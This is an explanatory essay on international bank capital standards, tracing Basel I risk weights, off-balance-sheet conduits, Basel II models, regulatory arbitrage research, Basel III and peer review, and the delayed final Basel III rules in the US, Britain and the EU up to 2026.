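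Singer's contrast case is securities firms, which trade shares and bonds and advise companies on selling them. Their regulators also tried to agree on a common capital standard, through the International Organization of Securities Commissions. British and other European officials wanted a deal, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission had much less reason to want one. American securities firms led the world and had come through the October 1987 stock market crash without a disaster that would have turned Congress against the commission. Its existing rule was also stricter than the proposed compromise. Its chairman, Richard Breeden, refused to accept a lower standard for the sake of agreement, and the talks collapsed in 1992.

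On this view, fear of losing business, the usual explanation for a race to the bottom, can also push governments to cooperate, provided that a financial scare comes at the same time and the country that wants the deal has a market others can't do without. But it is easier to see afterwards that a regulator had run out of options than to predict it, and the theory explains who will ask for a standard but not how good the standard will be. Two other political scientists, Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, argue less charitably that American politicians wanted to satisfy angry voters by tightening bank rules, and used the Accord to pass some of the cost to Japanese banks. Both explanations are consistent with the Accord's focus on equal treatment and with a minimum set near the existing level.

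### How the 8 percent rule worked

Under Basel I, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight, added up the results, and needed capital equal to at least 8 percent of the total. At least half of that had to be "tier 1" capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and past profits. The rest could be "tier 2", a looser category that included some long-term debt repaid only after deposits.

| Asset worth $100 million | Risk weight | Capital needed |
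|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a government in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0% | none |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8 million |

A bank that owned all four would have assets of $400 million but risk-weighted assets of only $170 million. It would need $13.6 million of capital, or 3.4 percent of its total assets.

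The weights were deliberately crude so that supervisors in a dozen countries could apply them in the same way. Their worst fault was giving every company the same weight. A bank had to hold as much capital against a loan to the safest company in the country as against a loan to one near bankruptcy, even though the risky loan paid a much higher interest rate. Banks therefore had a reason to keep risky loans and move safe ones elsewhere.

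### Moving a loan off the balance sheet

A bank that keeps the $100 million company loan needs $8 million of capital. It can instead set up a separate company, known as a conduit, to buy the loan. The conduit raises the $100 million by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt that usually falls due within a month. The buyers are mostly money market funds, which want no risk, so the bank promises to buy the paper if the conduit can't find new buyers when it falls due. The bank's capital calculation now includes only this promise, not the loan. Regulators multiply the amount promised by a conversion factor to get an equivalent loan amount, then apply the risk weight and the 8 percent requirement.

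The capital requirement depended on how the bank labeled its promise. A credit guarantee, which paid even if the loan defaulted, had a conversion factor of 100 percent. A liquidity line, which paid only if the conduit's assets were not in default, was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of buyers. Basel I set its factor at 50 percent if the line ran for more than a year and at zero otherwise, so banks wrote 364-day lines and renewed them.

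| Where the $100 million company loan sits | Conversion factor | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's own books | not applicable | $8 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity line of more than a year, Basel I | 50% | $4 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity line of up to a year, Basel I | 0% | none |
| The same short line, United States from 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |
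| The same short line, Basel II's standard method | 20% | $1.6 million |

In practice the capital saving was often slightly smaller, because many conduits also had a credit guarantee covering 5 to 10 percent of their assets. That guarantee required $0.4 million to $0.8 million of capital on this loan.

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains why a liquidity line was in effect a credit guarantee. Banks defined default by events that took time to occur, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set level, but the commercial paper fell due within weeks. If the assets started to go bad, investors declined to renew, and the bank had to pay them in full before a default was declared.

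Using records from the rating agency Moody's, the three economists counted 301 conduits at the start of 2007, when liquidity lines covered about 61 percent of the conduits' commercial paper. By July the outstanding paper had reached $1.3 trillion, twice the January 2004 total and more than all outstanding short-term US government bills. Citigroup's conduits owed $93 billion, roughly as much as its tier 1 capital. The conduits of ABN AMRO, which RBS was about to buy, owed $69 billion against tier 1 capital of $31 billion.

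To test whether banks did this to save capital, Acharya and colleagues followed 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper backed by liquidity lines. There was no such link for paper with credit guarantees, which covered nearly the same risks but saved no capital. Conduits also earned their sponsors less than the avoided capital would have cost: about 0.1 percent of assets a year, judging by the few banks that published figures, compared with about 0.4 percent. On the $100 million loan, a bank that made $100,000 a year would have lost about $300,000 with full capital.

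The trouble began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held American mortgage securities. Buyers of commercial paper lost confidence in conduits everywhere, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Sponsors repaid every investor whose paper was backed by a liquidity line or credit guarantee. Only 2.5 percent of the paper defaulted, all of it covered by weaker guarantees. Acharya and colleagues estimate that sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion and outside investors between $2 billion and $5 billion. These estimates assume losses of 5 and 15 percent of the assets, because banks generally did not publish their actual rates. State Street, which did, lost nearly 23 percent. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain than the totals because it comes from records of who was repaid.

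None of this required a bank to leave its country, and there is little sign that regulators tolerated it to lure banks from one another. After the collapse of Enron, which had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, American accounting officials ordered banks to put conduits back on their published balance sheets. But in July 2004 the four federal bank regulators permanently exempted these assets from the main capital calculation and applied the 10 percent factor instead, reasoning that full capital would overstate the sponsors' risk. The market, which had been flat for three years, then grew quickly. Most European regulators also left their capital rules alone when new accounting standards brought conduits back onto balance sheets.

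Spain and Portugal required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Both had adopted the same Accord as their neighbours, so any other government could have set this rule without a new agreement. If a country had done so alone, its banks would have lost a profitable line of business, but almost all of the profit came from holding less capital. The rule did not make Spanish banking safe in general, and many of Spain's savings banks later failed on ordinary property loans at home.

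### Basel II and banks' own models

The Committee had noticed that its weights were too crude. In 1996 it let banks use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Basel II, which it published in June 2004, extended this approach to loans. A bank could follow a standard method based largely on credit ratings or, with its supervisor's permission, estimate for itself how likely each borrower was to default within a year.

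The Committee's formula turns that estimate into capital. It works out how many borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, subtracts the defaults expected in an average year, and multiplies the difference by the share of each loan that the bank would lose. It then adds something for loans with a long time to run. Suppose a bank puts the chance of default on its $100 million loan at 1 percent, would lose 45 percent if that happened, and has two and a half years to wait for repayment. The bad-year default rate is about 14 percent, and the bank needs $7.4 million, close to the old $8 million. If it puts the chance of default at 0.25 percent instead, the bad-year rate falls to about 6.4 percent and the bank needs $4 million. (The Committee later raised all these results by 6 percent.)

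A default rate of 1 percent is hard to distinguish from one of 0.25 percent. A bank with 400 such loans should expect four defaults a year at the higher rate and one at the lower, so a few good years can make risky borrowers look safe. The bank also benefits from a low estimate. Its supervisor must approve the model, but may be lenient to help domestic banks.

In 2013 the Committee tested how much the models differed by asking 32 large banks to rate the same set of loans to governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a 10 percent capital ratio, the choice of model could move the reported ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, enough to bring it down to the 8 percent minimum. Most of the banks were within one point. The Committee concluded that most of the variation in banks'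 actual risk weights came from differences in what they owned, and the rest from the practices of banks and supervisors. BIS nevertheless describes the variation as "worrying" and says that many people lost faith in the ratios during the crisis.

Basel II also seems to have weakened a stricter national practice. Although the FSA would not raise the general minimum, it set a separate ratio for each British bank in confidential letters to the bank's board. Aiyar and colleagues found that these ratios averaged 10.8 percent between 1998 and 2007 and ranged from 8 to 23. The ratios had tended to rise when the economy grew quickly, but after 2006 they fell even though growth was speeding up. Aiyar and colleagues suggest that supervisors added less to the minimum once Basel II was expected to measure more of the risk. Basel II also cut the risk-weighted assets of many British banks, so they needed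 less capital to meet a given ratio.

The FSA also set higher capital requirements for small banks than for large ones. The average was 12.3 percent for the smallest quarter of banks and 9.5 percent for the largest quarter. These figures can't show whether regulators favoured the banks most able to move or thought that large banks, which spread their lending more widely, were safer.

### Do banks follow lax rules across borders?

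Conduits exploited a gap that most countries shared, but economists have also looked for banks moving business between countries with different rules. The broadest study, *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012), tracked lending by banks from 26 countries to borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. It scored each country's rules using three worldwide surveys of regulators, and controlled for distance, language, income and the quality of the legal system.

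Banks' foreign lending grew faster from countries with strict capital rules and towards countries with lenient ones. When a country's rules were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical gap between countries, its banks' foreign lending grew 1.05 percentage points faster a year. Lending to a country with rules stricter by the same amount grew 0.77 points more slowly. These effects are substantial, since average growth was only 2.9 percent a year. Large banks based in strict countries were also more likely to own subsidiaries in lenient ones.

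Lax rules alone did not attract much money, however. They had a much stronger effect in developed countries that protected property and lenders' rights. In a separate calculation of the money flowing into each country, one standard deviation of stronger creditor rights went with 6 points of extra growth in those flows, far more than any banking rule. Banks preferred light regulation, but good courts mattered more to them. A country with good courts therefore has more to lose from strict rules than a poor tax haven does, but it also has more to attract banks with.

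Houston and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, with governments rewriting rules in response to money flowing in or out. They tried to rule this out by predicting each country's rules from characteristics such as its latitude, ethnic diversity and years of independence. The results survived, but latitude is a doubtful choice because it is closely tied to national wealth and could affect lending in other ways. They mention only in passing that most countries in the surveys tightened their restrictions on what banks could do between 1999 and 2006, but this finding matters more for the argument about a race to the bottom. Banks were moving money towards lighter rules, but most governments were not, on this measure, loosening theirs to keep up.

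Strict rules at home may also change how banks behave elsewhere. Ongena, Popov and Udell, in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 European countries. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home, the subject of the Basel Accords, had the same effect "to a lesser degree", a qualification absent from a 2011 draft of the study. The effects were larger when home supervisors were less effective. Popov (2012), in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*, concludes that reducing risk in one market may push it into another. If so, strict rules in one country can increase risk in its neighbours, whereas the usual complaint is that lax financial centres do this.

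Not everyone regards such movement as harmful. Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 purchases of banks by foreign buyers between 1995 and 2012 in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*. They found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than the countries of the banks they bought. Share prices generally rose when purchases were announced, and rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter. Karolyi concludes that some regulatory arbitrage is not a concern. A well-supervised owner may well improve a weak bank, but share prices measure only shareholders' gains.

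The British ratios allow the cleanest test of how much foreign banks offset the effect of a strict rule. Under the Concordat, the FSA set capital requirements for British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, while foreign branches in London followed their home countries' rules. Aiyar and colleagues compared 104 banks under FSA capital rules with 173 foreign branches between 1998 and 2007, using 132 changes in individual banks' requirements. Cause and effect are normally hard to separate in such a study, because regulators may raise a bank's requirement in response to reckless lending. This was less of a problem here because the FSA paid little attention to banks' loans, so its changes were close to random with respect to lending.

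When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement, the bank lent less. Foreign branches competing for the same customers then lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction. That is substantial, but most of the reduction remained, even though London had more foreign branches than banks under the FSA's capital rules. The true offset could be larger, because the study did not count loans made directly from abroad or bonds that companies sold instead of borrowing from a bank. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2011 that a country's tightening would be diluted if foreign lenders were "completely free to step into the gap". Basel III, the Accord that followed the crisis, addressed part of this problem by asking home supervisors to apply one kind of extra requirement to their banks' lending in the country that imposed it.

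## Basel III and peer review: how bank standards rose together after 2008

Many of the banks that governments rescued in 2008 had met the international capital standard until shortly before they failed. In September 2010, the central bank governors and supervisors who oversee the Basel Committee agreed on a stricter standard, Basel III. Most large banks met it well before the deadline, and several governments set stricter requirements of their own.

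### What the new standard required

The main change was to core capital, which is shareholders' money and retained profits. According to the Basel Committee's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), the minimum rose from 2 percent of risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent, and a new "capital conservation buffer" of 2.5 percent brought the total to 7 percent.

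The old 2 percent minimum also let banks count assets that lose their value when a bank fails. When one bank buys another for more than the other's net assets are worth, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. Suppose a bank has core capital of 5 for every 100 of risk-weighted assets, but 3 of the 5 is goodwill. It easily passes the old test, but Basel III subtracts the goodwill first, which leaves the bank with 2, less than half the new minimum.

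A bank may use up its buffer in a bad year, but the closer it comes to the minimum, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. The Committee meant this limit to solve a collective action problem. Some banks had kept up their payouts while their capital shrank, presumably because a bank that cut its payouts alone would have looked weak. National authorities can add up to 2.5 percent more when lending grows too fast, and home supervisors also apply this extra requirement to their banks' lending abroad.

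The governors gave banks more than eight years to comply.

| From 1 January | Minimum core capital | Conservation buffer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 2% | none | 2% |
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% |
| 2014 | 4% | none | 4% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7% |

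The largest banks must also hold extra capital, under a surcharge that began to apply in 2016. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, first named these banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Committee's method scores each bank on its size, its links to other banks, how hard it is to replace, its complexity and its business abroad. The surcharge ranges from 1 to 3.5 percent, though no bank is in the top group. On the November 2026 list, JPMorgan Chase is alone at 2.5 percent. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China is one group below, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). For the $100 million company loan discussed earlier, core capital rose from $2 million to $7 million at an ordinary bank, and to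 $9.5 million at JPMorgan before any additional American requirements.

Banks' actual capital rose too. The Basel Committee's first study of the new rules, based on figures from the end of 2009, put large banks' average core capital at 5.7 percent of risk-weighted assets. Without the stricter deductions and risk weights, the same banks' average was 11.1 percent. By June 2025 the average under the new rules was 13.9 percent, according to the Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*. Their core capital had grown from €1,203 billion in June 2011 to €3,029 billion.

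### From a summit promise to a published grade

The Basel Committee still had no legal power over anyone, so governments built a system to make its standards harder to ignore. The system started with promises by the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest rich and developing economies, which began coordinating financial reform at its Washington summit in November 2008. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, the leaders promised new capital rules by the end of 2010. (They also promised to reform derivatives markets, where regulators relied more on control over market access.) A finance minister who wanted to weaken the capital rules now had to go back on a promise made by their own head of government.

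The Committee also grew in 2009 from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding members that included China, India, Brazil, Hong Kong and Singapore. Genschel and Plümper's savings-tax case shows why this mattered, since the outsiders there would have profited from other countries' strictness. The same year, the G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) out of an older, smaller forum. The FSB cannot fine or overrule anyone, but it reports to the leaders on which countries have kept their promises. In October 2011 it set up a common framework for this monitoring, under which the Basel Committee checks whether countries have put the banking rules into effect.

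The Committee's published evidence includes a record of which members have adopted the rules on time and a twice-yearly survey of how much capital banks have and how much more they need. The September 2011 edition of the record showed that six countries, including the United States, had not finished adopting Basel II (Lyngen, *Basel III*, 2012). For the survey, banks send their figures in confidence and the Committee publishes only totals, so it puts pressure on the industry as a whole rather than on any particular bank.

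The third is peer review, in which officials from other countries assess how fully a country has implemented the agreed standard and publish their findings. The Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme began in 2012. A team of foreign supervisors compares a jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, one component at a time, and estimates how much each difference changes the ratios of a sample of banks. The team questions the authorities and some of the banks. A separate review team and a board then examine the draft. The final report names the reviewers, includes the jurisdiction's reply and gives one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

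The reviewers ignore rules that are stricter than Basel's, so a country cannot make up for a gap in one area with stricter rules in another. They also assess only the rules, not how supervisors apply them, so Britain's grade would not have reflected the fact that four and a half people supervised RBS in October 2007.

### The EU falls short

By December 2014 the Basel Committee had found Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland compliant. That month it graded the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant. According to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014), eight of the EU's 14 components were compliant and four were largely compliant, but the other two lowered its overall grade.

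For banks that use their own models to assess loans, EU law required less capital against loans to small companies than Basel III did, and gave banks more freedom to treat lending to governments as riskless. The EU's more serious departure from Basel III concerned derivatives. If a bank has a currency contract with an airline, it loses money if the airline goes bankrupt, but the contract also loses value as soon as bankruptcy becomes more likely. Basel III added a capital charge for this second loss, but the EU exempted contracts with public bodies and with companies outside finance.

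Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, attributes these choices mainly to a wish to keep credit flowing to governments and companies, and to a habit of hiding banks' troubles. Lending to small companies is among the banking activities least likely to move abroad, so the discount on those loans looks more like domestic credit policy than an effort to stop banks leaving. The derivatives exemption is harder to classify, because a large European manufacturer could buy its contracts from an American bank.

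The EU suffered no penalty except embarrassment. In 2012 Michel Barnier, the commissioner for financial services, reacted furiously to a poor preliminary grade. Two years later, in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission welcomed the programme and pointed out that the EU applied the rules to all 8,000 of its banks, though they were written for large international ones. This is a weak defence because the EU could have exempted small banks without breaching the standard. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier, calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency", although their own heads of government had endorsed the accord at G20 summits.

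Bruegel thought the grade would hurt the EU in other ways. It argued that investors could not tell how much lower European capital ratios would be under the actual Basel standard, and that the EU would have less say over the next one, since in bodies like the Basel Committee "compliance is influence". The Committee reported that many of the jurisdictions it had assessed had already amended their rules, but the EU did not fix the main problems. In 2019 it widened the capital discount on loans to small companies, and it kept the derivatives exemption when it adopted the last part of Basel III in 2024.

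Supervisors have made up some of the difference. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervising large euro-area banks in November 2014, and Bruegel urged it to add requirements bank by bank. By the end of 2025, the ECB's binding additions averaged about 1.2 percentage points of core capital at the largest banks, and its non-binding guidance added about as much again. The ECB sets both according to each bank's own risks, not to improve the EU's grade.

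### Countries that went above the minimum

For years, many countries required banks to hold more capital than the agreed Basel minimum, which few would do if governments were racing to the bottom. In *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, Walter (2014) found that 53 of 132 countries required more total capital than Basel's 8 percent in 2010, about the same proportion as five years earlier. Almost no country officially required less.

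This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the strict countries were poor. Their governments had good reason to demand more capital, since they could not afford to rescue banks, but their banks also often hid bad loans. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesian banks reported capital of about 20 percent, compared with 12 percent for American banks, but nobody would have called them safer. Singapore is a better test. It set a minimum of 12 percent in 1992, all of it tier 1, and its bankers complained that this made them less profitable than foreign rivals. Between 1998 and 2007 Singapore halved the tier 1 requirement, but kept it above the Basel level.

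After 2010, rich countries with large banks also set capital requirements above Basel III's. Switzerland required its two biggest banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, to have total capital of 19 percent, including the 10 percent core capital that Haufler and Maier cite. Britain chose 10 percent core capital for the retail businesses that its large banks had to separate from their trading. The United States concentrated on the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so banks cannot improve it by adjusting their models. Basel III proposed a leverage ratio of 3 percent, and American regulators set 5 percent for the biggest banking groups.

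Walter explains this by domestic politics. Voters were angry about the rescues, and in Switzerland and Britain the banks were so large that the state might not be able to rescue them again. British officials had wanted a higher international minimum than they could get, so they had no reason to think the agreed one was high enough. US regulators applied the toughest rules to eight of more than 6,000 banks, which gave them the support of small banks and the populist wing of the Republican Party. In Germany and France, companies depended more on bank loans and tended to side with the banks.

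Walter also doubts how strict the new rules were in practice. Switzerland kept the 3 percent leverage minimum, and its central bank complained in 2013 that the two big banks had only 2.3 percent. The British government rejected a proposed 4.06 percent minimum. American accounting rules let banks offset far more of their derivatives than international rules do, so their balance sheets look smaller. Goldman Sachs had a leverage ratio of 7.71 percent under the American rules and 4.09 percent under the international ones, so the American 5 percent requirement could amount to about 2.65 percent by European standards. In 2014 regulators proposed bringing the calculation closer to Basel's. China promised to go slightly above the minimum ahead of schedule, then postponed its deadline when growth slowed.

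*On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent requirements for all the largest banks, 29 in total, collected by hand. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

| End of 2025 | Required core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Part added by national authorities | Required core capital per 100 of total assets |
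|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 11.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Switzerland | 10.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| United States | 10.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Euro area | 10.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| China | 9.0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Japan | 8.3 | none | 2.3 |
| Canada | 8.0 | none | 2.5 |

Canada's figure leaves out another 3.5 points that its supervisor expected but did not legally require. The last column changes the ranking because American and Chinese rules give assets higher risk weights. Some of the difference reflects riskier lending, but much of it comes from limits on banks' use of their own models. Baudino and colleagues suggest that British and European supervisors partly make up for lenient risk weights by requiring higher ratios. On either measure, no country has gone below the international minimum to attract banks, and four of the seven jurisdictions are well above it.

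Switzerland may soon go further. Credit Suisse reported core capital of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022 and collapsed less than three months later, when UBS bought it in a government-arranged rescue. One weakness was that Credit Suisse's Swiss parent had financed part of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. Suppose a parent values a subsidiary at 100 and has financed it with 40 of capital and 60 of debt. If it can sell the subsidiary for only 50 in a crisis, the loss uses up the 40 and takes another 10 from the capital that protects Swiss depositors.

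The Swiss government therefore proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital. In September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 to require 90 percent instead (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a lower-house committee backed the same figure in November by 13 votes to 12, and that UBS put the cost at about $16 billion. Politicians voted knowing that UBS might respond by moving. Foy (2026), in *'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?*, describes the bank's options as ranging from retaining billions more in capital to shrinking abroad. So far UBS has won a reduction from 100 percent to 90. Its balance sheet is larger than Switzerland's annual output, so most of the damage from a failure would fall on Switzerland, and the two-country example predicts strict rules in that case.

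### Why standards rose

The crisis best explains why standards rose when they did. The FSA had boasted of its thin staffing in 2005, but by 2010 it was arguing for higher capital requirements than other countries would accept. London had the same foreign rivals as before, but officials now expected a banking crisis to do far more harm. Fear explains less about why countries such as Canada and China agreed, since their banks had not needed rescuing. The new standards required little change from them. Chinese banks, for example, already had core capital ratios of about 10 percent in 2012.

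American and British pressure mattered less than it had for Basel I. French and German authorities resisted the higher requirements that British regulators wanted, and the agreed level was a compromise. *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?*, an editorial in the trade publication *GlobalCapital*, describes the American, British and Swiss additions to the Basel minimum as a race to the top. This is generous, because each country was making up for a minimum it considered too low, not trying to outdo the others.

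Peer review began two years after the 2010 agreement, so it cannot explain why governments agreed. It seems to have kept the adopted rules close to the agreed text where governments had no strong reason to depart from it. The EU had such a reason on some rules, and a bad grade was not enough to make it change its law.

Investors probably did more than peer review to make banks comply early. According to GlobalCapital's *Fitch sees banks hit Basel III ratios early*, the largest banks as a group had reached the required levels five years before the legal deadline. Most large banks still have more capital than the rules demand. But investors had tolerated thin capital before 2007, and they could compare banks only once a common definition of capital existed. Supervisors also used stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession, to push banks to hold more capital. Baudino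 and colleagues cite research finding that banks match their rivals' capital ratios, sometimes by choice and sometimes under official pressure.

Fear of a crisis fades with time, and several governments have recently loosened the requirements they had added to the Basel minimums. In April 2026 American regulators cut the leverage requirement for the largest banks to the Basel level, and they have proposed lower surcharges. Canada reduced its extra buffer from 3.5 percentage points to 3 in June. The Bank of England has lowered its benchmark for tier 1 capital across the banking system from about 14 percent to 13. None of these changes breaches the 2010 minimum for core capital, which suggests that the agreement works as a floor when political interest in bank safety declines.

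### A low floor, with lenders outside it

The level of the Basel minimum matters. David Miles, then a policymaker at the Bank of England, and two colleagues estimated that the best level of bank capital was around 20 percent of risk-weighted assets, nearly three times Basel's 7 percent. A leverage minimum of 3 percent lets a bank borrow 97 percent of what it invests. Bankers reply that requiring more capital would make loans more expensive, and economists disagree about how much. If every country in the table withdrew its additions to the minimum, Britain's largest banks would need almost two percentage points less core capital, and peer reviewers would not object.

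Basel III also applies only to banks, so lending can move to firms it doesn't cover. Walter reports that when Chinese regulators pressed banks to restrain lending after 2009, unregulated lending outside the banks expanded rapidly. The FSB found that financial assets held outside banks worldwide reached $256.8 trillion in 2024, after growing twice as fast as the banking sector that year. That total includes pension funds, insurers and investment funds, and much of it is not lending, so it overstates how much has escaped the capital rules. Banks also lend to these firms, and in 2021 Credit Suisse lost more than $5 billion when one of them, the private investment firm Archegos, could not pay.

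## The final part of Basel III: delays and dilution since 2017

The 2010 agreement raised the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, but banks could still use their own models to calculate a lower figure for those assets. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a package to limit these reductions, and in 2019 it finished the part that covers trading losses. American bankers call the package the Basel endgame, and British regulators call it Basel 3.1.

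Its main safeguard is the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the Committee's standard method, and the total it uses may not fall below 72.5 percent of the standard total. The $100 million company loan discussed earlier needs $8 million of capital under the standard method, but only about $4 million if the bank's model puts the chance of default at 0.25 percent. For a bank that made only such loans, the floor would raise the requirement to $5.8 million a loan, which is still 27.5 percent below the standard requirement.

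The Committee asked countries to start applying the package in January 2022, then allowed another year because of the pandemic. Japan and China introduced it in 2024, and other large jurisdictions have taken longer.

| | Lending rules start | Trading rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Basel timetable | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| European Union | January 2025 | January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2027, or January 2028 for banks' own models |
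| United States | not yet final | not yet final |

### The American plan changes direction

American regulators proposed their version in July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and two other large regional banks failed. It would have raised the affected banks' combined core capital requirements by 16 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and those of the biggest banks by 19 percent, according to Banking Dive.

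The 2017 package did not require an increase of that size. Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame*, a commentary by three American academics, argues that regulators had confused the question of whether to follow the international standard with the question of whether large banks needed more capital. They could have adopted Basel's method of measuring risk and lowered other requirements to keep the total requirement the same.

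Banks campaigned fiercely against the plan, arguing that it would make loans more expensive, push business abroad or to lenders outside the banking system, and weaken American banks against foreign rivals. By mid-2024 Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, had told Congress that regulators would largely start again. That September Barr outlined a softer version that would raise capital requirements by 9 percent for the biggest banks, but regulators never formally proposed it. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and froze new regulations. In June Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 plan, took over Barr's supervisory post.

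The regulators then changed a capital rule already in force. In November 2025 they replaced the 5 percent leverage requirement for the eight largest banking groups with Basel's formula, 3 percent plus half of each bank's international surcharge. According to Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), this lowered the average requirement to 3.9 percent in April 2026.

On 19 March 2026 regulators proposed a new version of the endgame for the largest banks, lower risk weights for other banks and a smaller surcharge for the eight largest. Together with planned changes to the stress tests, these three proposals would cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8 percent. A bank that needed $100 billion of core capital would have needed $119 billion under the 2023 plan and $109 billion under Barr's softer one. It would need about $95 billion under the new proposals, but that figure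 also includes the surcharge and stress test changes, so the comparison is rough.

In September 2026 the Fed adopted the stress-test changes by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks can now comment on the scenarios and models every year, and the Fed averages the test results over two years. The March proposals gave no compliance date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, thought this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get money for the work. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed would finish the rules shortly. Its board has scheduled the final vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026).

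### No models for loans, a ceiling for trading

The American plan is looser than Basel on trading but stricter on lending, where it would stop banks from using their own models altogether. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called this ban the plan's most significant departure from the international standard and pointed out that it leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors.

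For trading, banks could keep using their own models without an output floor, and the standard method would instead cap the capital they need. The table shows the effect when the standard method requires 100. It applies the floor to trading alone, although Basel applies it to the bank's total.

| Requirement from the bank's own model | With Basel's floor | Under the American proposal |
|---|---|---|
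| 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 |

A bank could therefore use its model's figure when it was low and ignore it when it was high. Barr, the only member of the Fed's board to vote against the proposals, warned in a *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that other countries would follow the US in omitting the floor. He counted more than 20 material ways in which the proposals were more lenient than Basel and feared a "race to the bottom".

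Bowman called the departures modest and said that many had little effect on capital. Some exist because American law forbids regulators to rely on credit ratings when they set risk weights. That law doesn't explain the ceiling on trading requirements, or the lighter penalty for risks that have too little price data for a bank to model reliably. Basel requires extra capital for those risks because errors in modeling them are the hardest to detect.

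Judging by Barr's figures, though, part of the plan would raise requirements. The lower surcharge would cut the largest banks' core requirements by 3.8 percent, and the trading and stress-test changes would together cut them by 5.8 percent. If those estimates can be added, the rest of the plan must raise requirements by nearly 5 percent, because the net cut is 4.8 percent. Regulators expected the endgame proposal on its own to raise capital slightly at banks such as JPMorgan and Citigroup, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

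### Britain, the EU and Canada wait for Washington

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, published nearly final rules in September 2024 and moved their start from July 2025 to January 2026, partly because of other countries' timetables. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, it postponed them for another year, to January 2027, after consulting the Treasury. The Bank of England cited uncertainty about American timing and "competitiveness and growth considerations". The trade publication Central Banking's *Bank of England delays Basel III implementation until 2027* described the delay as bowing to pressure.

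In July 2025 the regulator kept the new date for most of the rules but proposed delaying those on banks' own trading models by another year. It said other countries' timing was still uncertain, White and Tabahriti reported for Reuters. The regulator published the final rules in January 2026 without substantive changes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

So far Britain has delayed the standard without repealing it. The regulator has moved the start back by two years in total, but it shortened the phase-in each time, so banks must still comply fully by January 2030, as it first proposed.

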